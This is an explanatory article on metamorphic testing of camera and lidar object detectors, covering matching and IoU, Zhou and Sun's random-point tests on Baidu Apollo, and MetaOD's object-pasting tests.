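# Metamorphic relations for testing object detection and lidar perception

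## How a detector can be tested without knowing the right answer

An object detector is a program that takes in sensor data and outputs a list of the objects in view, such as cars, pedestrians or traffic lights. The ordinary way to test one is to compare its list with a correct list, which someone has to prepare for every scene. Metamorphic testing doesn't need a correct list. The tester runs the detector on a scene, changes the scene in a known way, runs the detector again and checks whether the two outputs are related as the change implies. For example, if adding a thin haze makes a nearby truck disappear from the list, something is wrong.

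### What goes in and what comes out

A camera detector takes in an image, a grid of coloured pixels. For each object it detects, it outputs a bounding box (a rectangle around the object), a class and a confidence score between 0 and 1. In *TigAug* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a tool for testing traffic-light detectors, a label consists of five values: two coordinates for the box's top left corner, two for its bottom right corner, and the state of the light. Users of a detector normally set a confidence threshold and discard every box below it. With a threshold of 0.5, a box whose score drops from 0.51 to 0.49 disappears from the output, although the detector's internal estimate has hardly changed.

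A lidar sends out laser pulses and records where they bounce back. One scan gives a point cloud, a set of 3D points, each with a reflected intensity. The detector's boxes are now cuboids, and it must give each one a category, a position, an orientation and an extent (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *AmodalBox*). The points often cover only a small part of an object's surface, so the detector must infer the rest of the cuboid.

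Object detection is an early stage in an automated driving system. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual design, of which Baidu's Apollo and Nagoya University's Autoware are open-source examples. Perception software identifies objects from sensor data, often by sensor fusion, which combines camera, radar and lidar data. Tracking links the detections of each object from frame to frame. Prediction estimates where moving objects will go, planning chooses the vehicle's trajectory, and control turns that trajectory into steering and braking commands. Some newer systems replace most of these stages with a single end-to-end network that maps sensor data directly to commands. Module-level tests examine one module, such as the perception software. System-level tests run the whole driving system, including the vehicle's motion, usually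 in a simulator. A failure to detect a pedestrian in a module-level test may or may not lead to a collision in a system-level test.

### The test-oracle problem

In software engineering, a test oracle is any means of deciding whether an output is correct. For detectors, the usual oracle is ground truth, which means labels drawn by people or supplied by a simulator. Labeling flat images is fairly cheap. *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection* (2025) estimates that each box takes 7 seconds of human work, or costs $0.036 from a cheap annotation service. At those rates, the 39,597 original boxes of KITTI, a widely used set of driving images, would take about 77 hours or cost about $1,400. Drawing cuboids in point clouds is harder, and a manufacturer needs them for far more scenes than KITTI contains.

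Even paid-for labels can be incomplete. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had annotators go over KITTI again and found 63,348 objects, 60% more than before. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, the increase was 40%. However, many of the new KITTI objects are small or lie in regions that the original annotators had marked "don't care". When Penquitt and colleagues counted only objects at least 40 pixels high with a confidently agreed class, the missing boxes in KITTI came to 2.4% of the original number. Ground truth is therefore fairly good for large, clear objects but poor for distant or crowded ones.

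Machines can now do much of the labelling, at roughly a hundred-thousandth of the annotation service's price according to *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection*. But machine labels come from another detector, which can also make mistakes. Lee and colleagues trained lidar detectors on automatically generated cuboids from nuScenes, another driving dataset, and their best results ranged from 68.4 out of 100 for cars to 15.3 for construction vehicles and 7.2 for trailers.

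Spending more money would not solve the problem of specifying what a detector should recognise. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) argue that rules can only partly define a human category such as "pedestrian", and that people also need examples. Yet ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety, assumes that engineers can specify a component's safety requirements completely. A training set does not replace a specification, which covers an unlimited number of cases. The set is finite, and nobody can guarantee that it represents what the car will encounter.

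Labelling firms deal with incompletely specified classes daily. For *RE for AI in Practice*, Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 practitioners and researchers and heard of guidelines that did not specify whether a construction worker is a pedestrian. *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (2025) adds the case of a pedestrian's reflection. In *Checklist to Transparently Define Test Oracles for TP, FP, and FN Objects* (true positives, false positives and false negatives), Hoss (2023) concludes that nobody can fully specify a test oracle if the classes of road user it checks for cannot be fully specified.

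### Checking outputs against each other

Long before anyone applied the method to detectors, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed a way to test programs that lack an oracle (a practical way to check whether an output is correct). One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. In a large network, it is hard to check that a path is the shortest. But if every link runs both ways, swapping the start and destination must leave the distance unchanged, so a program that returns two different distances has a bug.

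A search engine is a more familiar example. Somebody who searches for hotels in Lisbon and gets 800 results has no practical way to check that the list is complete. Adding "with a pool" to the query should only narrow the results, so if the new query returns 900, at least one of the two answers is wrong. The first query is the *source input* and the second is the *follow-up input*. A *metamorphic relation* is the rule that links the outputs a program should give for such related inputs, and a pair of outputs that breaks the rule is a *violation*. *Test Adequacy for Metamorphic Testing* (2024) divides a metamorphic relation into an input part (here, the second query is the first plus a filter) and an output part (the second results are a subset of the first).

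A violation does not show which output is wrong. *Metamorphic Testing for Pose Estimation Systems* (2025), which covers software that locates people's joints in pictures, notes that the software may be wrong on the original image, the modified image or both. Suppose a tester brightens a night photograph and the detector then finds a pedestrian it had missed. The relation fails because the outputs differ, but the detector is right about the modified image. A violation with no real error on the modified image is a *false alarm*.

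The fault can also lie in the change itself. If artificial fog hides a car completely, there is nothing for a detector to find, and a badly made image may look unlike anything a camera would record. Lu and colleagues judged 27.9% of their synthetic traffic-light images unnatural, though they found that these had little effect on the measured performance. A relation therefore depends on the assumption that the change has the stated effect on the scene and no other.

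### Three forms of relation

Write D for the detector, x for the source input and T for the change, so that T(x) is the follow-up input.

The simplest relation is invariance, D(T(x)) = D(x), which requires the detector's output to stay the same when the input is transformed. It suits changes that don't move the objects, such as light rain or a slightly overexposed camera. Lu and colleagues use it for their weather and camera effects.

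Other changes move or alter the objects, and the output should then change in the same way: D(T(x)) = T(D(x)). This property is called equivariance. For example, shifting an image 50 pixels to the right should shift every box by the same amount, except for boxes that leave the frame. Equivariance also applies to changes that aren't geometric. When Lu and colleagues turn a red light green, they expect the detector's old output with "red" replaced by "green".

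Containment, written D(x) ⊆ D(T(x)), is weaker than invariance. It requires everything in the original output to remain in the follow-up output. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots* (Valle, Segura and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that looks for lesions in a medical image. If a tester attaches an extra, independent region to the image, the program should still report every lesion it reported before. Containment fits changes that add something, such as pasting an extra object into a photograph or scattering stray lidar points away from the road. The lidar change made Baidu Apollo lose obstacles. Because containment allows additions, it cannot expose a ghost object that appears only in the follow-up output. A tester can tighten the relation by requiring the pasted object to appear as well.

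### When two sets of boxes agree

Much early metamorphic testing of driving software dealt with steering models, which output a single number, the steering angle. Testers can compare two outputs by subtracting one from the other and deciding how many degrees of difference to allow. A detector outputs a set of boxes. The number of boxes varies, and they have no identifiers to show which box in one set corresponds to which box in another, so the tester has to match them before comparing them. Comparing only the number of boxes would miss the error when a detector loses a cyclist but adds a box where there is no object.

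Strict equality is also unsuitable, because boxes drift by a few pixels under almost any change. *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (2025), on testing detectors that pool data from several viewpoints, notes that it can produce many false alarms for this reason. Testers therefore measure overlap using intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, or the same ratio of volumes for cuboids. IoU runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical boxes.

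Two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels, one 20 pixels to the right of the other, share an area 80 pixels wide and 100 high, or 8,000 square pixels. Together they cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 8,000 = 12,000 square pixels. Their IoU is 8,000/12,000, or 0.67, so they count as the same object under the common threshold of 0.5.

That threshold allows larger sideways shifts for wider boxes. A shift passes if it is no more than a third of the box's width, which is 33 pixels here but only 10 for a distant pedestrian 30 pixels wide. Shifts in different directions add to the error. Moving the second box 20 pixels down as well lowers the IoU to 6,400/13,600, or 0.47, which fails. Cuboids can also be misaligned in a third dimension. Hoss reports that the nuScenes tracking challenge, instead of using overlap, pairs objects of the same class whose centres lie within 2 metres of each other on the ground.

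Pairing usually follows a greedy procedure, which *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), a study of pedestrian detectors, describes. The procedure sorts the detected boxes by confidence, highest first, and matches each one to the reference box it overlaps most, provided the IoU is at least 0.5. Each match is a true positive. A detection is a false positive if the reference box it overlaps is already matched, or if it doesn't reach that threshold with any reference box. Unmatched reference boxes are false negatives. An ordinary test uses ground truth as the reference, while a metamorphic test uses the source output, moved along with the image if the relation is one of equivariance.

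Greedy matching can pair the wrong boxes when objects are crowded together. For example, suppose four boxes of 100 by 100 pixels lie in one row. The two in the source output have their left edges at pixels 26 and 80, and the two in the follow-up output have theirs at pixels 0 and 50. The follow-up box at 50 has the higher confidence, so it is matched first, to the source box at 26, with an IoU of 0.61. This leaves the follow-up box at 0 with the source box at 80, where the IoU is only 0.11, and the tester records one missed object and one extra. Pairing 50 with 80 and 0 with 26 would give IoUs of 0.54 and 0.59 and no discrepancy. One-to-one matching with the Hungarian algorithm finds such pairings because it minimises the total distance over all pairs at once.

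After matching, a source box without a partner is a missed object and a follow-up box without a partner is an extra one. If a box has moved so far that it fails the threshold, it is counted twice, as a miss and as an extra. To recognise displacement, a tester can pair boxes at a loose threshold and then apply a stricter one to each pair. The two boxes with an IoU of 0.67 would match at 0.5 and count as displaced at 0.7. Even then, the result may have little bearing on driving. Hoss describes a detector that has boxed only the rear end of a truck. The match fails, although the rear end is the part that matters for the car behind.

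Average precision (AP) condenses results over many images into one score per class. Precision is the share of detections that are hits, and recall is the share of reference objects that the detector found. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) explains the usual computation, which ranks the detections by confidence, calculates precision and recall after each one, and takes the area under the precision-recall curve. Suppose there are four real objects and five detections, which in order of confidence are hit, hit, false, hit, false. The hits come at precisions of 1, 1 and 0.75, and each adds a quarter to recall. The detector never finds the fourth object, so AP is (1 + 1 + 0.75)/4, or about 0.69. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all classes, and many authors also average it over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95.

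Lu and colleagues use mAP to decide whether outputs agree, and report that it fell by 39.8% for four traffic-light detectors when they changed the test images. The figure is useful for comparing detectors, but it doesn't show which light was missed in which image. It still relies on ground truth, because their tool starts with labelled images and alters the labels along with the images.

### Consistent mistakes

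A detector can satisfy a relation and still be wrong. In the extreme case, a detector that never reports anything satisfies invariance, equivariance and containment. Its output is the same before and after rain, an empty list shifted 50 pixels is still empty, and the empty set is contained in every set. Only the tightened version of containment, in which the pasted object has to appear, would catch it. Real detectors fail less completely, but in the same way. One trained on too few pictures of wheelchair users may miss the same person in sunshine, in drizzle and in a mirrored image, and comparing the three outputs will not reveal the mistake.

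Chen and colleagues proposed metamorphic testing in 1998 to complement other ways of choosing tests, and recent work still uses it that way. Valle and colleagues ran 9,320 pairs of source and follow-up tests on models that control robot arms from images and everyday-language instructions, and they recommend using metamorphic relations together with ordinary oracles. For example, an ordinary oracle can detect that a robot failed to pick up an apple, while a metamorphic relation can detect that a robot picked it up but swerved on the way because of an irrelevant object added to the far side of the table.

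## Random lidar points that made Baidu Apollo lose obstacles

A lidar detector should still report the pedestrian in front of the car when an insect flies past beside the road. Zhou and Sun (2019), in *Metamorphic testing of driverless cars*, expressed this as a containment relation and tested Baidu's Apollo against it. They added random points to lidar scans outside the drivable area, and Apollo often reported fewer obstacles. With 1,000 added points, the number of reported obstacles fell in a third of the scans.

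### Apollo's lidar pipeline

Zhou and Sun reported the problem to Baidu on 10 March 2018. Apollo 2.5 dates from 19 April 2018, so they must have tested an earlier version. Its lidar software worked in five stages, which Apollo's *3D Obstacle Perception* describes.

The first stage uses a detailed map to filter out buildings, trees and other background. The map supplies the outlines of roads and junctions, and the area inside them is the *region of interest*. The filter lays a grid of 25-centimetre squares over the surroundings, up to 70 metres from the sensor, and marks each square as inside or outside the region. It then looks up every lidar point in the grid and outputs a list of the points inside the region.

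The second stage, segmentation, finds the obstacles. Apollo views the scan from above and divides it into 512 by 512 cells, reaching 60 metres from the sensor in each direction, so that a cell is about 23 centimetres wide. It describes each cell by eight numbers:

- the height and the intensity of the highest point
- the mean height and mean intensity of all the points
- the number of points, and whether there are any at all
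- the cell's direction and distance from the sensor

A convolutional neural network takes in these numbers and processes the grid by repeatedly combining each cell with its neighbours. For every cell, it estimates the probability that the cell belongs to an object, along with the object's centre, height and type. Apollo ignores cells with an object probability below 0.5 and joins cells that point to the same centre into a cluster. It then discards any cluster with a confidence below 0.1 or with fewer than three lidar points, and classifies each remaining cluster as a vehicle, pedestrian, cyclist or unknown.

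In the third stage, a box builder fits a box around each cluster. The fourth stage is a tracker, and the fifth smooths each obstacle's type over time, so that a cyclist isn't briefly classified as a pedestrian. Zhou and Sun tested the filter, the segmentation and the box builder, which they considered the most fundamental stages. They did not test the tracker, the type smoothing or Apollo's radar.

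### The relation and the experiment

Let A be a lidar scan and A′ the same scan with a small number of extra points scattered outside the region of interest. Let O and O′ be the sets of obstacles that Apollo reports for the two scans. The relation is O ⊆ O′. Baidu describes the filter as discarding points outside the region, and Zhou and Sun derived the relation from that description. In practice, the extra points could come from airborne particles or sensor noise.

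Unlike artificial fog, the added points cannot hide anything, because all the original points stay in the scan. They are less realistic, though. A real insect usually blocks a laser pulse that would otherwise have hit something behind it, so it replaces a point instead of adding one, and a random position may put a point inside a wall. This makes it hard to say how often such scans would occur on the road, but the detector should still find any pedestrian it found in the original scan.

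The scans came from a demonstration recording that Baidu engineers made on 6 September 2017 with a Velodyne HDL-64E lidar. Zhou and Sun ran three series of tests, adding 10, 100 or 1,000 points to each frame. For each series, they drew 1,000 frames at random and ran the software on each frame before and after adding the points, which made 6,000 runs in all. Each new point had a random height, between the lowest and highest points in the frame, and a random intensity chosen in a similar way. A frame normally held more than 100,000 points, so even the largest addition was about 1% of the scan.

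Fuzzing is an established technique that feeds random data to a program, but fuzzers normally check only for crashes. A program that stops detecting a pedestrian keeps running, so Zhou and Sun used the metamorphic relation to notice such errors.

They counted a violation whenever the follow-up output had fewer obstacles than the source output. The last column below adds the sampling error as a 95% interval, calculated from their counts. The calculation uses Wilson's formula because it suits small percentages.

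| Points added | Violations in 1,000 pairs | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27 | 2.7% | 1.9% to 3.9% |
| 100 | 121 | 12.1% | 10.2% to 14.3% |
| 1,000 | 335 | 33.5% | 30.6% to 36.5% |

In one frame, three cars disappeared after the addition of 1,000 points. In another, ten points were enough to remove a pedestrian.

Zhou and Sun also compared the counts for each of the four obstacle types and found losses in all of them. Cars had the highest loss rate, followed by pedestrians, cyclists and unknown objects. These rates are per frame, and a frame with eight cars and one pedestrian has eight chances to lose a car, so the ranking doesn't mean that a given car is easier to lose than a given pedestrian. Some of the losses may also be changes of type. If Apollo relabels a car as "unknown", the number of cars falls but the total stays the same.

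### What a falling count means

The relation requires O to be contained in O′, but Zhou and Sun compared only the sizes of the two sets because that was easier to program. If O is contained in O′, then O′ has at least as many members as O, so a fall in the number proves that something in O is missing from O′. The check can miss other violations, and Zhou and Sun note that it is less strict than the relation.

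The relation can miss a real loss, because if a pedestrian disappears and a ghost object appears, the number of detected objects stays the same and the pair passes. Such swaps are probably uncommon. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) found in separate experiments that points added blindly to Apollo's scans never produced a false obstacle.

The opposite mistake, a false alarm, is harder to rule out. Suppose the source output contains a car and a ghost, and the follow-up output contains only the car. The pair counts as a violation because the number has fallen from two to one, but the follow-up output is correct. Apollo made an error on the original scan, but it hasn't lost a real obstacle. Comparing the full sets would not help, because the ghost is missing from O′ and so the subset relation fails too. Somebody has to check whether the missing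 object was really on the road.

The number of reported obstacles can also fall because Apollo merges two obstacles into one. It may group the points from two pedestrians walking side by side into two clusters in the first run and one in the second. Apollo then reports one fewer obstacle, but a car that steers around the larger box still avoids both people.

So at least 33.5% of these pairs broke the subset relation, but the share in which a real obstacle vanished could be higher or lower. Zhou and Sun describe the missing objects in their two examples as real but cite no label or camera image to confirm this. Three cars vanishing together are hard to explain as false detections, but a single small cluster of points marked "pedestrian" could more easily be one. Matching the boxes and checking the 27 pairs from the ten-point series by hand would have resolved most of this uncertainty with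 little effort.

### Whether the added points were responsible

Some detectors give slightly different outputs when they run twice on the same input. Zhou and Sun report no control in which they reran the unchanged frames and counted how often the number of obstacles fell anyway, so some or even all of the 27 violations with ten added points could come from this variation.

Variation between identical runs casts much less doubt on the larger series. It doesn't depend on how many points a tester adds, so it should cause about the same number of violations in each series. Even if it caused every violation at ten points, it would account for only 3 or 4 percentage points of the 33.5% violation rate at 1,000 points. The rest must come from the added points. The finding that stray points can change Apollo's output is therefore solid, but the more striking claim that ten are enough most needed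 a control.

The violation rate grew more slowly than it would if every added point had the same independent chance of causing a violation. In that case, a rate of 12.1% at 100 points would imply more than 70% at 1,000, but the actual rate was less than half of that. This is probably because frames differ. Some contain an obstacle that Apollo only just detects, such as a distant pedestrian with few lidar points, and a small disturbance is enough to push it below a threshold. Others contain only large, nearby cars, which Apollo still detects under almost any disturbance. If this is right, the added points mostly expose detections that were already weak.

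The intervals in the table were calculated as if the frames were independent. But the frames all come from one recording on one morning, and two frames a fraction of a second apart show nearly the same street, so the real uncertainty is larger. No interval calculated from this recording applies to other cities, rain or a different lidar.

### How points beside the road can affect obstacles on it

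If the filter removed every point outside the region, the network would receive the same input with and without the added points, and its output should be the same apart from variation between runs. Zhou and Sun did not isolate why the output differed, but Apollo's code and documentation narrow the possibilities.

The filter itself is unlikely to be why obstacles were lost. Xie (2019) goes through its code in *Perception LiDAR Obstacles HD Map RoI Filter*. The code checks whether each point's horizontal position falls in a marked square, regardless of the point's height or any other points. An added point therefore cannot cause the filter to drop a point that belongs to a pedestrian.

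The segmentation stage's "use_full_cloud" setting is a better candidate. When it is on, as it is by default, Apollo computes the eight numbers for each cell from the whole original scan, including the points that the filter has rejected. A few paragraphs earlier, the same documentation misleadingly states that only the points inside the region go into segmentation.

With the setting on, a single point can change a cell considerably. If a cell of pavement has five points at ground level, adding one point 3 metres up raises its maximum height from 0 to 3 metres and its mean height from 0 to half a metre. A point added to an empty cell makes it count as occupied. Because the network combines neighbouring cells over larger and larger distances, a change beside the road can shift its estimates for cells on the road. A pedestrian covers only a few cells, and if the object probability of those cells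 falls below the threshold, Apollo no longer detects the pedestrian. A small shift in the estimated centres could also merge two clusters into one.

Under this explanation, an insect would have to be closer than the 100 metres in Zhou and Sun's example to affect detection. With the documented settings, the network's grid ends 60 metres from the sensor in each direction, so a point at 100 metres falls outside it. Zhou and Sun describe how they chose the height and intensity of the added points, but not their distance from the car. Any points beyond the grid would have had no effect through this mechanism.

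The explanation is also easy to test by switching the setting off and repeating the experiment. If the violations stopped, the rejected points would be the cause. Any that remained would have to come from variation between runs or from an error elsewhere in the code. Zhou and Sun do not report which settings they used, and nobody appears to have published this comparison.

Whether the result reveals a fault depends partly on how one justifies the relation. *Validating Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes tests of Apollo, uses the term *metamorphic exploration* for testing with relations that the tester only supposes to hold. A violation may then expose a misunderstanding of the system instead of a defect. This applies if the relation is read as a claim about how the filter works, since Zhou and Sun reasonably inferred from Baidu's description that outside points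 have no influence, while the default setting allows them some. But the relation can also be justified without the documentation, because a speck beside the road is no reason to stop reporting a person on it. By that standard, each real loss among the violations is an error, whatever the settings were meant to do.

### From single frames to a moving car

Zhou and Sun write that ten random points could make the car fail to detect an obstacle "with 2.7% probability". That figure is the share of frames in which the total number of obstacles fell, so the chance of missing any particular obstacle is lower. If every frame had ten obstacles and each affected frame lost one, a rate of 2.7% per frame would be 0.27% per obstacle.

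The duration of a loss also matters. The lidar produces more than a million points a second, in roughly ten frames, so 2.7% of frames is about one every four seconds and 33.5% is about three every second. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers 1.4 metres in one frame, so losing an obstacle for a single frame would hardly affect the driving, but losing it for two seconds could be fatal.

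The tracker can bridge short gaps in detection. It predicts where each known obstacle should be in the next frame, compares the prediction with the new detections, and deletes tracks that go too long without a detection. *Apollo 感知模块核心算法详解*, an unofficial Chinese guide to more recent Apollo code, puts the limit at 0.3 seconds, or about three frames. The tracker can't make up for a missed detection if the obstacle has never been detected before, as with a pedestrian who has just stepped out from behind a van.

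The published rates are not enough to work out how often losses last longer than that. If frames were independent, a rate of 33.5% would give three affected frames in a row about 4% of the time. But a weak detection that fails in one frame may well fail again in the next, when the pedestrian is still far away and has few points, and that would make long gaps more common. On the other hand, consecutive affected frames might each be missing a different obstacle. Zhou and Sun drew their frames at random and did not follow any obstacle through time, which would have required consecutive frames with new noise in each.

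Other sensors can also detect an obstacle that lidar misses. Apollo's documentation describes a design that combines lidar tracks with radar and keeps an obstacle as long as at least one sensor still has a result for it. Later versions add cameras. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) found that Apollo performed better in simulated tests with camera and lidar together than with lidar alone. A module-level test of the lidar software does not capture these effects.

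### Baidu's reply and later versions

Zhou and Sun's report became issue 3341 on Apollo's public GitHub page. Baidu's perception team answered nine days later, on 19 March 2018. It acknowledged the error ("It might happen") and suggested that "models can be fine tuned using data augmentation". Data augmentation means training a network on altered copies of its training data, in this case presumably scans with stray points added. Zhou and Sun note that their follow-up scans could be used for this.

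The reply confirms that the behaviour was possible, but not how often it happened or why. It treats the problem as a weakness of the trained network. If the rejected points entered through the default setting, switching it off would have been a more direct remedy than retraining, though it might have reduced accuracy, since Baidu may have trained the network on full scans. Retraining was also difficult for outsiders. Autoware, which reuses Apollo's trained network, warns on its page *lidar apollo instance segmentation* that there is no training code for it.

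Apollo's documentation also describes the network supplied with the software as a "sample for experiment purpose only". Zhou and Sun present Apollo as the onboard software of Baidu's vehicles. Those vehicles may well have used the same pipeline, but it is unclear whether they used the same trained network, and the violation rates depend on the network.

On 18 March, between the report and the reply, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road with a bicycle in Tempe, Arizona. Zhou and Sun begin their article with the crash and point out that the Uber car carried the same type of lidar they used in their experiment. They had no access to Uber's software, so the Apollo results are not evidence about the cause of the crash.

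Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the experiment on a later version of Apollo, or a fix that refers to the issue. Related studies have tested other changes to sensor data. In *Metamorphic Testing Harness for the Baidu Apollo Perception-Camera Module* (2023), Zhang, Towey and colleagues changed the brightness of parts of camera images and found inconsistent detections. *Evaluating the Robustness of LiDAR-based 3D Obstacles Detection* (2024) reports that removing as few as two lidar points can noticeably reduce the performance of the detectors it covers, including Apollo's.

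Apollo has since changed its main lidar detector. The documentation for version 6.0, *Lidar Perception*, names PointPillars, a network that groups lidar points into vertical columns before looking for objects. The version 7.0 edition introduces Mask-Pillars, an improved form that finds more of the obstacles in two public datasets. According to the unofficial guide, recent code also offers CenterPoint, which looks for the centres of objects, and keeps the old segmentation network as an option. Autoware's *reference implementation* uses CenterPoint by default but lets users select "apollo".

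The 2018 rates do not carry over to these newer detectors, which divide the scan differently and were trained differently, but they could still be vulnerable to the same kind of disturbance. According to the unofficial guide, Apollo's PointPillars accepts at most 32,000 columns per scan and 20 points per column. If a scan already reaches one of these limits, an added point could replace a real one, unless the software has first removed everything outside the region.

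## Pasting an extra object into a photograph

If a new object appears in a scene, such as a bicycle leaning against a wall, a camera detector should still report the cars and pedestrians in the rest of the picture. Shuai Wang and Zhendong Su built a testing tool, MetaOD, on this expectation. They described it in a 2019 preprint and presented it at ASE, a software engineering conference, in 2020. MetaOD pastes objects into photographs, and it found tens of thousands of violations in eight detectors, four of which were commercial services.

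### Setting the pasted object aside

As before, D is the detector and x is the original photograph. Let x′ be the photograph with an object pasted in, and let P be the detections of the pasted object in D(x′). MetaOD requires D(x) = D(x′) \ P, where the backslash means "without".

Unlike the containment relation that Zhou and Sun used on Apollo, this relation also forbids unexpected boxes elsewhere in the picture. A pair can therefore fail because an object is no longer detected, an unexpected box appears, a box moves too far, or a label changes, for example from "truck" to "bus".

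A pair can pass even if the detector misses the pasted object, in which case P is empty. This is sensible because the pasted object is the least realistic part of the picture. If the detector stops detecting a pedestrian whose pixels are unchanged, the editing is a less likely cause.

The tester knows where the pasted object is, so they can usually tell easily which boxes belong to P. A single box drawn around both the pasted car and the real car next to it is harder to classify. If the tester puts this box in P, the real car counts as missing. If not, the box may be too large to match the real car's original box. Either mismatch makes the pair fail, although the error may be as harmless as when Apollo merges two obstacles. The result also depends on the IoU threshold at which two boxes count as equal.

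### Cutting out, choosing and placing the object

MetaOD works in three stages: extraction, selection and insertion. Extraction builds a stock of cut-out objects from existing photographs. *ObjTest*, an open-source tool that can also remove and replace objects, uses a simple method. Rembg, a background-removal program, makes the cut-outs, and a person keeps the clear and clean ones. The tool then lays a cut-out over a photograph and saves the new image with its label.

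Selection determines which cut-out goes into which photograph. Pasting a sofa onto a motorway is a valid test of the relation, since the detector should still find the cars around it. But a developer with limited time may ignore a failure that only a sofa can cause, and would take one caused by an extra car more seriously.

Insertion needs the most care because the pasted object can hide something already in the photograph. If a pasted van hides most of a pedestrian, the detector can lose the pedestrian without making a mistake, and the violation is a false alarm. The simplest safeguard, which requires no ground truth, is to reject any position where the cut-out overlaps a box from the source output. The cut-out may still cover an object that the detector missed in the original photograph, but that does no harm, because an object that isn't in D(x) doesn't have to be in D(x′). In a crowded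 street, however, the only free space may be somewhere unrealistic, such as the sky.

### What the number of violations means

Wang and Su tested four commercial detection services and four pretrained models from the programming interface of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. Companies such as Amazon and Google sell detection as an online service, so a customer can send a photograph and get back a list of objects without seeing the model. Metamorphic testing suits these services because it needs only their outputs.

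"Tens of thousands" is a count, which a tester can easily raise by pasting objects into more images. A rate per image, or preferably per original object, would allow comparisons between detectors.

The count may also include false alarms, because the equality fails whether the detector loses a pedestrian or finds one it had missed in the original photograph. If many violations come from objects whose scores are close to the threshold, pasting could push those scores across it in either direction. A fair share of the violations might then be improvements, but someone would have to look at the images to find out.

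The results for the commercial services apply to the models the companies were running at the time. A company can replace the model behind its service without changing anything a customer sees, so the results may not hold for the services sold under the same names in 2026.

Wang and Su also retrained a model on images that had caused errors, and its mAP rose 13%, from 9.3 to 10.5. But 9.3 is a very low score. *Testing Deep Learning Models for Image Analysis Using Object-Relevant Metamorphic Relations* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) lists four ordinary detectors for COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, with scores from 28.0 to 37.0. A model this weak might improve with almost any additional training, so the two scores alone don't show that images from failed tests are better training material than the same number of other images, or that a well-trained detector would gain as much.

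The preprint described MetaOD as the first metamorphic testing system for object detectors. The conference version's abstract omits this claim and emphasises the techniques for making diverse, natural-looking images. The claim was debatable, since Tian and colleagues applied metamorphic relations to detectors in the same year.

### How a pasted object can affect a distant one

A detector's output for one object depends on more than that object's own pixels. In a convolutional network like the one in Apollo's lidar software, the output at one position can depend on a large part of the photograph, called its *receptive field*. Detectors based on transformers, a newer type of network, can relate any part of an image to any other in a single step. A small dark shape is more likely to be a car on a road than on a kitchen table, and a network learns such regularities from its training images. Pasting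 in an object changes the surroundings, which can lower another object's score below the threshold.

Removing duplicate boxes can also cause changes. Many detectors produce several overlapping boxes for each object and then apply *non-maximum suppression*. This keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every box of the same class that overlaps it by more than a set IoU, and repeats with the remaining boxes.

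For example, suppose a real car has two candidate boxes, A with a score of 0.90 and B with a score of 0.60. Normally A deletes B. A tester then pastes in another car, whose box scores 0.95 and overlaps A heavily but B only slightly. The new box deletes A, so B survives. The real car's box has moved from A to B, even though the network gave A and B the same scores as before. This can only happen where boxes overlap, or along a chain of overlapping boxes, so it cannot explain why an isolated object on the far side of the photograph disappears.

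A limit on the number of candidate regions could cause such a distant effect. Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, first selects a fixed number of regions that seem most likely to contain an object and then classifies only those. If a pasted object takes up several of these places, it may displace a weak candidate anywhere in the image.

Saving an edited photograph as a JPEG compresses it again, which can slightly alter pixels all over the image and may also change the detector's output. A tester can check for this by saving the unedited photograph the same way and running the detector on it. Pasting in a patch of plain road is another useful control, because it edits the image without adding an object.

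MetaOD's violations show that outputs changed after an object was inserted, but not which of these mechanisms was responsible. Nobody outside the company can inspect a commercial service's candidate boxes. With an open model, a tester can print the scores before thresholding, switch off the suppression step and repeat the failed tests.

### Objects that float or have the wrong size

A pasted car may hover above the road, be too small for its position or be brightly lit in a dark street. *Testing Object Detection for Autonomous Driving Systems via 3D Reconstruction* (2021) criticizes earlier metamorphic tests for such flaws. If an image doesn't look real to a person, a detector's failure on it may be weak evidence of how well the detector works. The paper proposes reconstructing vehicles in three dimensions from real photographs. The method estimates the vanishing point, where parallel lines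 such as the edges of a road seem to meet, and uses it to place new vehicles in empty parts of the scene. The experiment used 500 driving photographs in a dataset from Baidu's Apollo project.

In *Semantic Image Fuzzing of AI Perception Systems*, Woodlief, Elbaum and Sullivan (2022) copied cars and people from one real street photograph to another instead of using 3D models. Their images came from Cityscapes, a dataset in which people have labelled every pixel as road, car, building and so on. They tested segmentation models, which assign such a label to each pixel instead of drawing boxes around objects.

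Woodlief and colleagues pasted each object at the same pixel coordinates it had in its original photograph, so that its size would suit its position. They then applied three checks:

- The vanishing points of the two photographs had to lie in the same quarter of the image.
- The lower left corner of the object's bounding box had to be on the road.
- The median brightness of the object had to be within about 2% of the median brightness of the area it would cover.

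They didn't add shadows, because the dataset lacks the information needed to work out where they would fall. They allowed overlap, because a car that partly hides another is normal in traffic and makes an interesting test. In one resulting image, a car stands on top of a person walking a dog.

The tool made 50,000 images with an added car, 50,000 with an added person and 50,000 with an existing car recoloured. Adding an object took about 0.6 seconds, while Woodlief and colleagues cite more than 90 minutes for labelling one image of a driving benchmark by hand. They ran five models on all the images and compared each output with the human labels, which the tool had edited to match the new image. They counted a test as an inconsistency if the share of correctly labelled pixels fell by at least one percentage point from the original photograph to the edited one.

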